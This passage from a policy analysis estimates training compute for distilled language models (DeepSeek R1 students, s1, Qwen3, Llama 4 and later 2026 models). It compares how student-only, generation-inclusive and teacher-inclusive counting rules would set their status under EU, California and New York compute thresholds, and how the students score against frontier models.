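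An inheritance rule would also have to define "teacher", because three models shaped the dataset without writing any of the traces. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade the two Qwen models' attempts and sort the questions by subject, and they used the Qwen models' mistakes to decide which questions to keep.

### Qwen3's small models

Alibaba's Qwen team owned both the teacher and student models in Qwen3. It pre-trained eight models on about 36 trillion tokens and put the two largest through its full programme of reasoning training. One is a dense model with 32 billion parameters, and the other uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token. The team distilled the other six models from these two.

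The team distilled the students in two phases. It first trained them on answers written by the teachers, some with reasoning and some without, and then used on-policy distillation. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the second phase took 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning from the same starting point took 17,920. The distilled version scored 74.4% on AIME 2024 and 63.3% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 67.6% and 61.3% for the version trained with reinforcement learning.

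At the speed assumed for s1, 1,800 GPU hours would be about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.15% of the model's pre-training compute. Reinforcement learning would add about 1.5%. Neither amount would change the model's legal status, but the better training method again has the lower compute total.

According to *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the team also used older Qwen models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and code for the pre-training data, and to clean up trillions more that another model had extracted from documents. If a 72-billion-parameter model produced 5 trillion of these tokens, that took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, over five times as much as training the smallest student. All eight models used the same data, so adding the generation compute to each model's total would count it eight times, the same double-counting problem that arises with teachers' training compute.

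The smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, has 600 million parameters and used about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP for pre-training. These figures match the Commission's unnamed example of a small model that just passes the 10^23 threshold. If that example is Qwen3-0.6B, the model that illustrates the Commission's rule of counting only the student's compute is a distilled one.

The two teachers used about 6.9 × 10^24 and 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training. Both are below the EU's upper threshold, so their students would inherit no status. The report says that the students learned from one teacher "or" the other, without specifying which student had which. But if a student learned from both at some stage, counting both teachers' compute in full would add 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP to its total, enough to put even the 600-million-parameter model above the threshold. The law would then presume that a model small enough to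 run on a phone rivals the most advanced in the world, even though it would not presume this of either teacher.

### Llama 4 and its unreleased teacher

Llama 4 is the closest real example to the invented company, with a very large private teacher and much smaller students on the market. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) introduced two open-weight, non-reasoning models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. Meta credited their quality to distillation from Behemoth, a model it was still training, which had nearly 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active. According to Lockwood's technical notes, *llama 4*, Meta abandoned Behemoth before release because it performed poorly.

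Training Behemoth on 30 trillion tokens, the size of the data mixture that Meta describes, would take about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta may not have finished the run, but even a partial run would probably have passed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Meta used 32,000 GPUs at 390 trillion operations per second each, which together would reach that threshold in just over nine days. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would have taken about three months.

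Scout and Maverick each use 17 billion parameters per token. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives about 40 trillion training tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick, which works out at 4.1 × 10^24 and 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Estimates based on hardware use are higher. Microsoft's catalogue page *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* lists 5.0 million GPU hours for Scout and 2.38 million for Maverick. At Behemoth's speed per GPU, that would be 7.0 × 10^24 and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, although the smaller models probably used the chips less efficiently. The two methods differ by more than the Commission's 30% tolerance, but both put the students below 10^25 FLOP.

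Meta made Maverick by codistillation, which means it trained Maverick over the same period as its teacher, Behemoth. Training Behemoth already produced predictions about its training data, so Meta could reuse them as targets for Maverick with little extra compute. These predictions covered most of Maverick's data, and Meta ran Behemoth separately on the rest.

This makes Maverick's status under the current EU rule uncertain. Scoring 22 trillion tokens with Behemoth would take about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put Maverick above the threshold even without the compute used to update Behemoth's parameters. But most of the forward passes used for scoring were also part of Behemoth's own training, and the Commission excludes compute used to train a parent model. If only the passes run outside Behemoth's training count, Maverick's total is less than 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta would have the better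 argument on the wording of the exclusion, but the Commission could answer that the shared passes contributed directly to Maverick's capabilities.

The exclusion also favors training the teacher and student at the same time. If Meta had finished Behemoth first and then used it to score all of Maverick's data, it would have had to count 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP of teacher compute. By training both at once, it could count less than half as much and produce essentially the same student.

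Less is known about Scout. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a review of the published information, describes Behemoth as a teacher for both Scout and Maverick, but Meta explains the method only for Maverick. If Behemoth scored all of Scout's data, the scoring took up to 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

### The results under each rule

The table applies the four rules. The teacher-inclusive count includes all of the teacher's training compute. A training run or forward pass used for two models counts once. The Qwen3 figures are based on the assumption that 5 trillion tokens came from a 72-billion-parameter model.

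| Student | Student-only (FLOP) | Generation-inclusive (FLOP) | Teacher-inclusive (FLOP) | Inherits status at 10^25? | Above 10^26 under any rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 student, Qwen 32B | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 6.9–7.6 × 10^24 | No | No |
| R1 student, Llama 70B | 6.3–6.6 × 10^24 | 6.3–6.6 × 10^24 | 0.98–1.07 × 10^25 | No | No |
| s1-32B | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 | Unknown | Unknown | Only if its teacher used about 10^26 |
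| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.3 × 10^23 | 8.5 × 10^23 | 0.56–1.3 × 10^25 | No | No |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 0.85–1.5 × 10^25 | No | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.2 × 10^24 | Under 8.6 × 10^24, or 1.5 × 10^25 with shared passes | 5.4–6.0 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.1 × 10^24 | Up to 2.7 × 10^25 | 5.6–7.9 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

Counting only the student's compute leaves every model below 10^25 operations. Status inheritance would cover the two Llama 4 models and possibly s1, if the law defines status by the teacher's compute. If a teacher also had to be on the market, the Llama 4 models would not inherit status from their teacher, Behemoth, which was not. In California and New York, the choice of rule makes no practical difference unless Gemini Flash Thinking used about 10^26 operations. New York's repealed clause would not have covered Llama 4, because Behemoth used fewer than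 10^26.

The tenfold correction proposed by Pistillo and Villalobos looks less attractive here than it did for the invented student. It would raise s1 to 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP because of 1,000 fine-tuning examples, while the same base model without them would stay at 3.5 × 10^24. It would also cover three of the R1 students, the two largest dense Qwen3 students and both Llama 4 models. A regulator could multiply only the compute used for distillation, but that would add almost nothing to the totals for s1 and the R1 students. The correction suits a student that learned from its teacher throughout pre-training better than one fine-tuned briefly at the end.

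### Comparison with the best models of the time

Because the EU judges high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models, the table compares the students with a leading model released around the same time.

| Student | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Leading model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best R1 student on each test | 72.6% | 65.2% | OpenAI o1 | 79.2% | 75.7% |
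| s1-32B | 56.7% | 59.6% | OpenAI o1 | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.4% | 63.3% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.0% | 84.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not listed | 69.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.0% | 84.0% |

The two sets of scores for o1 come from different papers and show how imprecise such comparisons are. AIME has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Muennighoff and colleagues' student came within one problem of its teacher's score of 60.0%. DeepSeek also warns that its models' training data may include rephrased versions of older test questions.

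None of the students matched the leading model on both tests. The best R1 students came fairly close to o1 in competition maths but were about ten points behind in science. In programming, the 32-billion-parameter student had a rating of 1691 on the contest site Codeforces, compared with 2061 for o1. Comparing the students with GPT-4o instead would change the result. The 7-billion-parameter student far exceeded GPT-4o's 9.3% on AIME and almost matched its 49.9% on GPQA Diamond. But GPT-4o was no longer among the most advanced models for this kind of problem.

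For the R1 students, the student-only count gives the most sensible result because it excludes models that fell short of the frontier, and DeepSeek could have calculated it easily. The full count would treat the Llama student differently from an equally capable Qwen student because Llama's base model was larger. R1 itself is the harder problem for the EU because it scored 79.8% on AIME and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, close to o1, with less than half the threshold compute. An inheritance rule cannot pass on a status that the teacher does not have, so the Commission would have had to designate R1 based on its capabilities.

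The student-only count is also best for s1. The 1,000 examples seem mainly to have brought out abilities that the base model already had, and the resulting model was well behind o1. Any rule that depended on Gemini's compute would make a university team responsible for a figure that only Google could provide.

The student-only count still works better for Qwen3, even though its developers could easily find the figures. Adding generation compute multiplies the smallest student's total by more than six because that student shares a dataset with much larger models. The full count could put the whole family above the threshold, although even the 235-billion-parameter teacher scored 71.1% on GPQA Diamond, 13 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro.

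Status inheritance is more useful for Llama 4, as long as the provider can rebut it. It would have given the Commission a reason to ask Meta about Behemoth, the teacher, which nobody outside the company could examine. Meta could then have shown that the students were not at the frontier. The Qwen team's tests support that view for the base models, since the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 base beat Maverick's on most of 15 benchmarks. Including Behemoth's compute would make Maverick's total about ten times the Qwen model's and so rank the two in the wrong order. The results are less one-sided for the finished models, where Maverick beat Qwen3 without reasoning by seven points on GPQA Diamond, and the tests come from a competitor.

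### These students and their successors in 2026

None of these students is close to the most advanced models of late 2026. Researchers now use them mainly as inexpensive test models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), for example, used R1 students and small Qwen3 models to test a new way to transfer one model's reinforcement learning gains to another.

Their fall in rank matters for the EU's test because the most advanced models keep improving while a released student's compute total stays the same. If Maverick had inherited Behemoth's status in 2025, the case for keeping that status would be much weaker now. An inheritance rule would need a date on which the status lapses, or a simple way for a provider to have it removed. Otherwise, the regulator's list of old students would keep growing.

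Some models distilled in 2025 have since been used as teachers. The Qwen team distilled the original Qwen3-30B-A3B from two larger models, and *Learning beyond Teacher* used an updated version to train models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. If the update left the teacher's pre-training unchanged, counting only direct teachers would add about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to each student's total. Also counting the two larger models could add up to 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP more.

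*Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral, a French developer, repeatedly pruned its Mistral Small 3.1 model to produce smaller ones and trained each on the original model's logits. Because the original was both the students' base model and their teacher, even a student-only count includes its training compute. A teacher-inclusive count adds only the compute for producing the logits, so the rules would give much closer totals for these models than for students trained from scratch.

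*Muted Distillation* (November 2026) describes a recent distillation in enough detail for a rough estimate of its compute. The student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, learned to carry out office tasks with software tools. It attempted the tasks itself, and a teacher with 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, scored the tokens without seeing the student's reasoning. On OfficeQA Pro, a test of questions about office documents, the student's score rose from 13.2% to 37.7%, compared with 50.9% for the teacher. The student also wrote about a third fewer tokens per task.

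The training for that test took 139 steps with 16 prompts each. Even if the student made eight attempts at every prompt and each filled the 64,000-token limit, the scoring and the student's training together took less than 10^20 FLOP. The teacher was probably below the EU threshold as well, because a model with 17 billion active parameters would need about 98 trillion pre-training tokens to reach 10^25. The student nearly tripled its score on a practical task, but its legal status would probably have changed only under a full count, and only if that count added enough compute from the teacher.
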